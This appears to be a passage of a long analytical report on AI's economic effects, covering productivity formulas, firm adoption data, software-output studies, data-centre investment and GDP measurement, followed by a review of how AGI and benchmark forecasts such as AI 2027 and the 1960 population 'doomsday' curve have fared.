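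Fast growth does not strictly require automated research. In the earlier saving example, a fully automated economy with cheap machines grows by 20 percent a year without any new technology. Automated research is also not enough if it proceeds slowly. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario includes it, and growth still takes six decades to reach about 3 percent. But full automation may depend on research, because someone has to invent the robots and the cheaper chips.

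Rapid automation of the whole economy, one of the five conditions, would make most of the others easier to meet, so the evidence on how quickly firms automate matters most.

### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity and the much higher one by Aghion and Bunel come from the same formula, which adds up cost savings. If a task accounts for 1 percent of an economy's costs and AI makes it 30 percent cheaper, the economy saves 0.3 percent of its costs and can use those resources for something else. Adding up the savings across all tasks gives

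TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

MIT Stone Center sets out the two sets of inputs, both from 2024.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
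| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

(With a labour share of 57 percent, Acemoglu's other inputs give the often-quoted figure of 0.71 percent.)

These differences multiply to produce the tenfold gap, and the share of exposed tasks matters most. Using Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent for that share in Acemoglu's calculation raises his ten-year gain to about 2 percent, and also using their 50 percent for the share of those tasks that can be profitably automated raises it to 4.3 percent. The first share is a judgement about what AI can do and the second is a judgement about adoption, so evidence of more capable models supports a higher value for the first but doesn't settle the second.

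The formula works well for a technology that makes a limited set of tasks somewhat cheaper, but it is much less useful for judging explosive growth. Even if AI could affect every task and firms found all of them worth automating, the formula gives a productivity gain of only 23 percent over ten years, or about two points a year, from a cost saving of 40 percent. It leaves out the new equipment that firms would buy, the new products they would invent and any speed-up in research. Those are the mechanisms that would produce fast growth, so using the formula to show that full automation could not cause it would be circular.

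### How many firms use AI, and for how much work?

Most American firms do not yet use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of businesses used it between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it six months later. Large firms are more likely to use it. Distribution Strategy's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) gives a figure of 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

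The figures are hard to compare over time because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025, it asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption under the old question had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, an increase of 68 percent. That implies a level of just under 10 percent, so most of the apparent jump to 18 percent by the end of 2025 probably comes from the new wording. The response rate is also low, at around 10 percent in one pooled period, according to a presentation published by the National Academies, although that still meant about 117,000 businesses.

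Workers report more AI use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) cites a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Part of the difference arises because the headline Census figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a company with 30,000. Some employees also use chatbots without their employer's involvement.

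None of these surveys measures how much work people do with AI. They count someone who asks a chatbot to polish one email a week as a user, just like a programmer who runs agents all day. The mid-2026 estimates by Korinek and colleagues, a reach of 14 percent and a use of 10 percent, imply that people did 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks with AI. Combined with their estimated gains per task, this implies that AI had raised productivity by a total of 0.25 to 0.4 percent. A gain that small, spread over several years, would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity.

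The gap between adopting AI and using it heavily explains why very capable AI has so far had little effect on output. But it also means the effect could become large even if no more firms adopt AI. If people used AI for half the work it can already do, its contribution to output would be five times as large.

### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied AI's gains in software development, where people use it heavily. They looked at more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a task alone.

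Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers in the same week would have been misleading, because many of those developers were probably using AI privately. Developers might also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it was. To reduce this problem, the researchers required the matched developers to be active on the same date and repeated the analysis with coding tools that do not use AI.

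The table shows the combined effect of all three generations, from the smallest unit of work to the finished product.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

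Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180 percent, but releases rose only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing a product, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy as a whole.

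They then checked whether consumers were using more software. More new apps appeared in Apple's and Google's app stores and in the Chrome extension store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces they studied. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Either way, this is a small example of the buyers' condition failing.

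The study counts a release with 20 new features the same as one with two, so its release figure could understate the gain. It also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, fill part of this gap with records of 300 million work events at 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. The number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent.

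Chen and Stratton found no sign that the finished tasks had become larger, which makes it less likely that the gain was hidden in bigger projects. Code review had become the bottleneck, as reviews took longer, involved more comments and sent more code back for changes. Their estimates of extra code are far below those of Demirer and colleagues, partly because they average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who barely use the tools.

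These bottlenecks may not last. In the GitHub data, the effect on releases grew as the tools improved, from 10 percent with autocomplete alone to 30 percent with all three generations together. Agents that wrote better code, or could review it reliably, would remove some of the remaining delay. But programming is the occupation where AI is most advanced and its work is easiest to check. Moll and Imas suspect that people who forecast very fast growth extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. An engineer at an AI company who sees code output multiply could easily make that mistake, because most of the increase never reaches customers.

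### Data centres and productivity

AI has already visibly affected the US economy through the construction of data centres. Spending on them and on the computers and communications equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). This spending counts towards GDP whether or not the chips ever make anyone more productive. It is evidence that investors expect AI to be valuable, but forecasters cannot count it as growth from using AI.

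AI investment also adds much less to GDP than the total amount spent. When an American company buys a $100 server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP, so GDP does not change. Furman, an economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to simulate the effect of AI investment above its earlier trend, which was 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75 percent of this extra spending went on imports. In the simulation, GDP was about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the boom. Because the boom began in mid-2024, this amounts to only about 0.15 percentage points of additional growth a year.

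Rising share prices had a similar effect, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the construction and the stock market raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. Some other activity shrank as the boom raised interest rates. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Furman's simulation suggests that if the boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year, even if AI kept improving and people used it just as much.

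Productivity figures come closer to measuring the gains from using AI, and so far they show little gain. Frey reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, rose by only 0.2 percent over the year. The two figures cover different periods, so that adjustment doesn't account for the whole difference between them. Both are well below the 3 percent growth of the computer boom.

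US productivity growth has picked up in recent years. Carollo and colleagues attribute this mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, although they expect AI to eventually have large and lasting effects. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs debatable.

If AI were already raising productivity substantially, productivity growth should be rising most in the industries that can use it most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), compared industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in highly exposed industries such as information and finance, but this difference had been fairly consistent over time. A widening gap between these industries and the rest would be better evidence of an AI effect than a rise in total GDP, which could also come from spending another $100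 billion on data centres.

### How long did electricity and computers take?

Earlier technologies took decades to affect output. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, but electrification took about 50 years to transform factories and city life, as Charles Jones recounts in an essay quoted by Conversable Economist. Computers were improving rapidly by the early 1970s, but productivity didn't surge until the late 1990s. A lag of about 25 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put a comparable surge from AI in the late 2040s, after the period Moll and Imas discuss.

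Part of the lag comes from the time it takes to replace existing capital. Investor Daily reports that the economist Nicholas Crafts found such technologies can have small or even negative effects on growth at first, because a year's investment is only a small fraction of all the capital in use. In the earlier saving example with a human workforce, a year's investment is about 7 percent of the capital stock, so replacing everything would take about 14 years even if firms bought only the new kind of equipment.

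The rest comes from reorganisation. Soto and colleagues distinguish the cost of running AI, which anyone can observe, from the one-time cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems, which is large and hard to measure. An insurer may find that AI assesses claims well but still have to connect it to old databases, change who approves payments and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) said that quality can stagnate or fall when workers rely on AI too much or use it for tasks beyond its abilities.

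There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity or computers did. Electrification needed power stations, wiring and new machinery, while anyone with a phone or laptop can start using a chatbot within minutes. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used AI tools by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers and the internet spread more slowly at comparable stages.

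Revenue is more informative than the number of users, because customers who do more work with AI usually pay more. Carollo and colleagues found that AI providers' revenue had grown so fast that companies producing AI models accounted for a noticeable part of the software industry's output by mid-2026. But revenue reflects the gains customers expect as well as those they have already made, and some customers are only experimenting.

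AI could also do some of the work of installing itself, which no earlier general technology could do. Connecting it to an old database is mostly programming, which agents are already good at. How much this shortens the delay depends on how much of the delay comes from such work. Suppose adoption would otherwise take 20 years. If programming accounts for half of that time and AI makes it ten times as fast, adoption takes 11 years. If programming accounts for 80 percent, adoption takes less than six years. Nobody has measured this share, and the review bottleneck in software suggests that even the programming will speed up less than writing code has.

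An AI that could manage the whole reorganisation, persuade customers and reliably check its own work would shorten the delay much further. Such an AI comes close to the definition of AGI, so the historical lags are a better guide to how today's tools will spread than to the years after AGI arrives. Even with AGI, factories and power stations would take time to build.

### What GDP misses

Moll and Imas also note that some of AI's benefits may never appear in GDP. GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so it misses much of the value of free services, such as internet search or a chatbot that explains a medical diagnosis.

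Falling prices cause a related problem. Suppose an accountant charges $200 to prepare a tax return and an AI program does it equally well for $5. If statisticians treat the two as the same service, they record a large fall in price and no change in real output. But Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If they miss the fall in price, they will record $195 less output, even though the customer still gets a completed tax return. The customer can spend the $195 on something else, and the gain would appear in the statistics only through that later purchase.

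Investment in AI is also hard to record. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that companies often treat the cost of training models and refining data as a running expense, so their accounts show no new asset even if the model will be useful for years. But GDP counts the huge spending on data centres immediately. The statistics can therefore overstate AI's contribution today and understate its wider effect on productivity.

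The US national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so government statisticians have to estimate its effects indirectly. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, compared industries and found early signs that AI raises productivity, but the results are fragile.

Mismeasurement could hide a modest effect but is very unlikely to hide explosive growth. If true growth were 10 percent and official growth 2 percent, statisticians would have to overstate inflation by about eight points every year. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so even if they understated the growth of software output by 50 points a year, they would miss only one point of GDP growth. The error could grow as AI spreads to medicine, law and education, where quality is hard to measure and spending is much greater.

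Better health could be the largest benefit that GDP leaves out. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-assisted research might give people decades more healthy life, and that such gains could matter more than faster growth. GDP would include spending on the treatments and whatever people produced during longer careers, but not the value of the extra years to the people living them.

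## How have forecasts of AI capabilities fared?

Every growth forecast that relies on AGI contains a forecast of what AI will be able to do and when. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and for decades the best-known ones were far too optimistic. Since early 2025, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress, at least in mathematics and coding.

### Scoring a forecast fairly

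A forecast needs a date and a measurable outcome to be scored. Even then, the measure may differ from what people care about. An example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One question asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes.

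Under the panel's rules, a Millennium Prize problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, that requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, so the institute can't accept it before late 2028. The answer for 2027 will be "no", even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, noticed the rule and gave a 2 percent probability for 2027, so his forecast will score very well.

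For 2030 he gave 40 percent, while the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20 percent. The institute took seven years after publication to reach a decision on the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier. A similar wait would make the answer for 2030 "no" as well, so the official result is a poor measure of whether forecasters foresaw the capability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally misdescribed a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

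Forecasters usually score probabilities with the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the probability they gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A person who gave 7 percent to something that happened scores 0.86, while a person who gave 50 percent scores 0.25. But events with a 7 percent chance happen about one time in 14, so a single bad score is weak evidence that someone forecasts badly.

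The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. The tournament dealt with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so this result doesn't show which group was better at forecasting AI.

The year a forecaster considers most likely for AGI is often earlier than their median, the date by which they think the chance reaches 50 percent. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is in 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI, that is an outcome they considered 80 percent likely.

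Newspapers covering *AI 2027* mistakenly compared the scenario's most likely year with newer medians from its forecasters, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, as of January 2026. Comparing his new median with 2027 instead makes the delay look like about three and a half years.

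How accurate forecasters look can depend on which forecasts are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the "loudest" public predictions. Five of its 11 had come due by September 2026, and only one of those was right, a forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90 percent of code. Predictions become loud partly because they are extreme, so a list of them will contain many failures. A list of benchmarks that AI has recently mastered would instead make forecasters look too cautious.

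### Simon's twenty years

In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, almost 30 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years.

Simon had good reason to be impressed by the programs of his time, some of which he had helped to write. They could prove theorems in logic, which educated people find difficult. He mistakenly took this as a sign that programs would soon do work that people find easier. Recognising a face or clearing a table turned out to be much harder for them, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. The programs also worked on small problems with exact rules, and their methods failed when the number of possibilities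 grew or the rules were unclear.

Computing power was far short of what the forecast required. The fastest computer of 1965 performed about three million operations a second. Erdil and Besiroglu's guess for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second, a speed the fastest computers didn't reach until 2008. Nobody had a reliable figure for the brain in 1965, but with a gap this large, a forecaster could learn little about the date from the programs' early successes alone.

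Later forecasts often put AGI a similar number of years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), citing a 2014 study by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that forecasters have tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead. It raises the question of whether recent surveys of AI researchers show the same tendency. A survey published in 2018 had a median forecast of 2061, and one carried out in 2023 had a median of 2047.

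The second date, 2047, was 24 years away, within the usual range. But the researchers' date had moved 14 years earlier, whereas repeating "about twenty years" would have moved it later as time passed. They were probably responding to real progress, though 2047 could still be wrong.

### Forecasts since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Annualised revenue in the table is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.

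| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
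| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on both tests were too low, and most other panellists' forecasts were even lower. He did better on the time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track in October. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

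Todd's two FrontierMath forecasts imply that the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) would double about six times in the four years after 2026. The odds actually doubled about four and a half times in the first nine months of 2026, roughly four times as fast as he expected.

He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. One is that he often forecast a pace between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. For example, if a time horizon doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four months on the new one, then over 16 months it grows about fivefold on the old trend and 16-fold on the new one. Someone who averages the number of doublings would expect about ninefold growth, which is about 45% too low if the faster trend continues.

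His other mistake was to assume that benchmark scores rise by a fixed number of points. When progress is steady, a low score tends to rise by a constant factor, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 percent and expects 6 next will guess too low.

The five rows in the table are weaker evidence than five independent successes or failures would be. Better models score higher, attract more customers and complete longer tasks, so a forecaster who misjudged the overall pace of progress would err in the same direction on most rows.

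Forecasters did better in another survey of AI progress in 2025, and some of their errors were overestimates. They expected AI to score 88 percent by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best model reached 81 percent. They also underestimated the AI companies' total revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concludes that forecasters as a group don't need to change their views much in response to overshooting.

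By the end of 2025, AI had already passed Todd's 2026 forecasts on two tests but was behind the survey's forecast on a third. His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress is strongest for 2026, for revenue and for mathematics.

### The mathematics surprise

AI researchers made the least accurate forecast. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after the survey, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

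Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He calls this forecast "woefully off", although it would score well under LEAP's rule. He had expected a bigger gap between difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need an original idea.

The researchers' median of 2054 is later than the 2023 survey's median of 2047 for human-level AI. This is odd, because an AI as good as people at every kind of work should be able to do what the best mathematicians do. The comparison is rough, since the surveys had different samples and were a year apart. Still, the mismatch suggests that some respondents answered each question without checking that their dates were consistent, which is a reason to treat both medians with caution.

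An early proof would be strong evidence for early AGI if researchers really considered such a proof one of the last things AI would manage, but software can check answers in mathematics, unlike in most work. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore better evidence about other work with checkable answers, including much of AI research. Moving all the other forecast dates 28 years earlier because of it would repeat Simon's inference from logic to all human work.

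### Company leaders

Todd found that company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Developments they expected in six months took between six and 18 months, so some took three times as long as forecast. If the ratio were the same for longer forecasts, a development they expected in two years would take between two and six years.

Industry leaders also got some things right that others dismissed. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI solved one about 20 months later. Mayland says Hassabis's remark influenced his own forecast more than anything else. Mayland's forecast of 40 percent for 2030 was twice the panel's median. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, predicted the wave of mathematical results, a forecast that the AI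 critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

These examples are easy to find now because they came true. Company leaders make many predictions, and they have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. But they also know about unreleased models, so their short-term claims about particular abilities deserve more weight than their claims about AI overtaking humans in general, which depend on much that no company has yet measured. In AI Forecast Ledger's list, the broad forecasts that AI would be smarter than any human and that agents would join the workforce both missed.

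### How AI 2027 scored

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes numbers and dates that make its scenario unusually easy to check. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, he correctly predicted controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. But he expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts.

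In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the new scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of AI progress with the predicted pace. If AI takes 15 months to reach a level that the scenario reaches in 10, its pace is 67 percent of the predicted pace. They put overall progress at about 65 percent, and in July they raised the figure to about 75 percent.

The table compares some of the predictions with what happened, using the February grading, the August one and Todd's revenue figures.

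| Subject | Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
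| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | yes | no sign of it |

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the results. When they averaged by category, such as benchmarks or revenue, which was the method they preferred, they got between 58 and 66 percent. When they averaged over individual predictions, they got 75 percent, and the median prediction was at 84 percent.

One of the most important grades is ambiguous because of an error in the original publication. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the team's published graph, which contained the error. Which figure is the fairer test depends on whether one is grading the model or what the team told readers.

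Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak measures of AI's practical abilities. AI's speed-up of AI research, which drives the whole scenario, had reached only 17 percent of its predicted value. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, which does reflect usefulness, had since moved ahead of the forecast.

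By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included. They had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the slowest, and this may explain part of the apparent improvement. They judged their prediction about public attention to AI to be their biggest error because the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase, though they suspect the survey was a poor measure. They also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security the scenario described.

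The research speed-up then appeared to overtake the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate for Anthropic that it was five months ahead. The move from far behind to ahead within nine months probably reflects both real acceleration and a change of evidence. The earlier grade used the team's own estimates, while the later one used METR's, which has a wide range. The speed-up is a weak basis for a grade in either direction because the result can depend so much on how it is measured.

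Forecasts made in words were harder to grade than numerical ones. *AI 2027* said that AI agents in 2025 would function more like employees, and its authors considered this fairly accurate. Sam Altman made a similar prediction, that agents would join the workforce in 2025, but AI Forecast Ledger graded it a miss. A grader could defend either verdict, because coding agents were spreading quickly by 2025 while agents for everyday errands found few users.

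*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review of the scenario's early predictions, found that reality was about a month behind at the end of September 2025, or moving at a little over 80 percent of the predicted pace since publication. It acknowledged that these predictions were the easiest to verify. They mostly extended trends already visible in April 2025. The most unusual predictions, about AI that takes over research and then designs a robot economy, concern 2027 and later, so the good results so far are only weak evidence for them.

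At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, an automated coder (AI that a company would choose over its human software engineers) would arrive in mid-2027, according to the August grading. At 60 percent, it would arrive in early 2028. These dates assume that progress continues at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, which could be wrong if chip supply grows more slowly or AI speeds up research more than expected.

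### The authors change their minds

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published forecasts often enough for others to follow how their views changed. The next table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as top-expert-dominating AI. It combines the dates in the AI Futures Project's history of the forecasts with the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues announced in April 2026.

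| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

By November 2026 the group's highest estimate was a 65 percent chance before 2028, so at least one member's median was earlier than Kokotajlo's had been when he published the scenario.

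In 2025, the forecast dates moved later because Lifland corrected errors in the team's model and took account of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and because Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario. In early 2026, coding agents improved faster than either had expected, and their sales rose sharply.

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, their medians were mid-2028 and mid-2030, and in August they were November 2027 and January 2030, both about two years earlier than in January. In November, METR's assessment also led them to bring forward their dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

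New evidence can justify a large revision to a forecast, but forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they could, they should already have made it. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and it then moved earlier five times in a row, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. That pattern suggests he was too slow to respond to the evidence. Kokotajlo made a similar shift sooner, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020.

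Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes a similar complaint about November. He thinks many of the people who shortened their timelines after METR's report should have done so months earlier, and he worries that some then went too far.

Lifland's adjustments to his own model show how hard it is to learn from past errors. In April 2025 the model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for flaws he might have missed. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than 2028, and he again chose a later date than the newer model's. Three months later, METR's estimate suggested that the newer model had underestimated the pace of progress.

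A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, changed direction in a similar way. In 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* calculated that AI was about four years from completing month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability, and the researcher became more sceptical of very early dates. By 2026, AI could handle programming tasks about 20 times longer than METR's tests suggested, if the results were easy to check. The researcher had expected a factor of only about four, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

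### What this says about AGI dates

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored against a benchmark, and until AGI arrives, only those that were too early can fail. Simon's forecast failed in 1985, while a forecast of 2060 can't fail until AGI arrives or 2060 passes. If AGI arrives in 2035, a forecast of 2027 will have been off by eight years and a forecast of 2060 by 25, but until then only the 2027 forecast will have looked wrong. The long list of failed AGI predictions is therefore weaker evidence against early dates than it seems.

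Recent benchmark forecasts have erred in the other direction, which supports earlier dates. The strength of this evidence depends on what people with different timelines expected. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. If they had given the 2026 results a 30 percent chance and people with long timelines had given them 10 percent, the results would triple the odds in favour of short timelines. Someone who had put the probability of short timelines at 20 percent should then raise it to about 43 percent.

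But some people have long timelines because they think benchmarks measure progress toward AGI poorly. Epoch AI gives the company Mechanize as an example and contrasts it with Lifland. Someone with this view could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still expect AGI in the 2040s. High scores aren't evidence against the view unless AI also succeeds at work that is hard to check.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), an economist objects that METR's report covers only how far AI can automate AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this automation may happen soon. They doubt that an automated AI researcher could quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field, because that may require data from those fields. Forecasters have no track record on this second step because no automated AI researcher exists yet.

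The record is most useful for forecasts one or two years ahead about work that software can check. For these, recent experience suggests that the faster trend is more likely to continue than to return to the old one. For AGI, the record is a reason to distrust narrow date ranges. Two careful forecasters who shared a model and most of their evidence moved their medians by two to four years within nine months of publishing *AI 2027*, then moved them back.

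Anthropic's AGI forecast, which is for "powerful AI" by early 2027, can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction precise enough to test and gave it about a 6 percent chance of coming true. Anthropic made the prediction about two years in advance. Some developments that company leaders predicted over shorter periods took up to three times as long as forecast, and a similar delay could push powerful AI to as late as 2031. If it hasn't arrived by early 2027, that would be evidence against Anthropic's date, but it would do little to show whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2031.

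## How have forecasts of AI-driven growth fared, and what are people staking on them?

Growth forecasts take longer to check than forecasts of AI's abilities, and few have reached their target dates. A 1960 population forecast reached its date in November 2026. It used the same kind of accelerating curve that Roodman later fitted to world output.

### The end of the world on 13 November

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. On that date, they wrote, the human population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Like Kremer three decades later, they assumed that a larger population grows faster, because people who communicate can solve problems together. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past world population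 and got

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles each time the years remaining until late 2026 halve. With 60 years left, doubling takes 30 years, and the next takes 15. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025 the population would have been doubling every six months.

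The curve fitted the historical estimates to within about 7 percent. The exact day was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explaining that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years.

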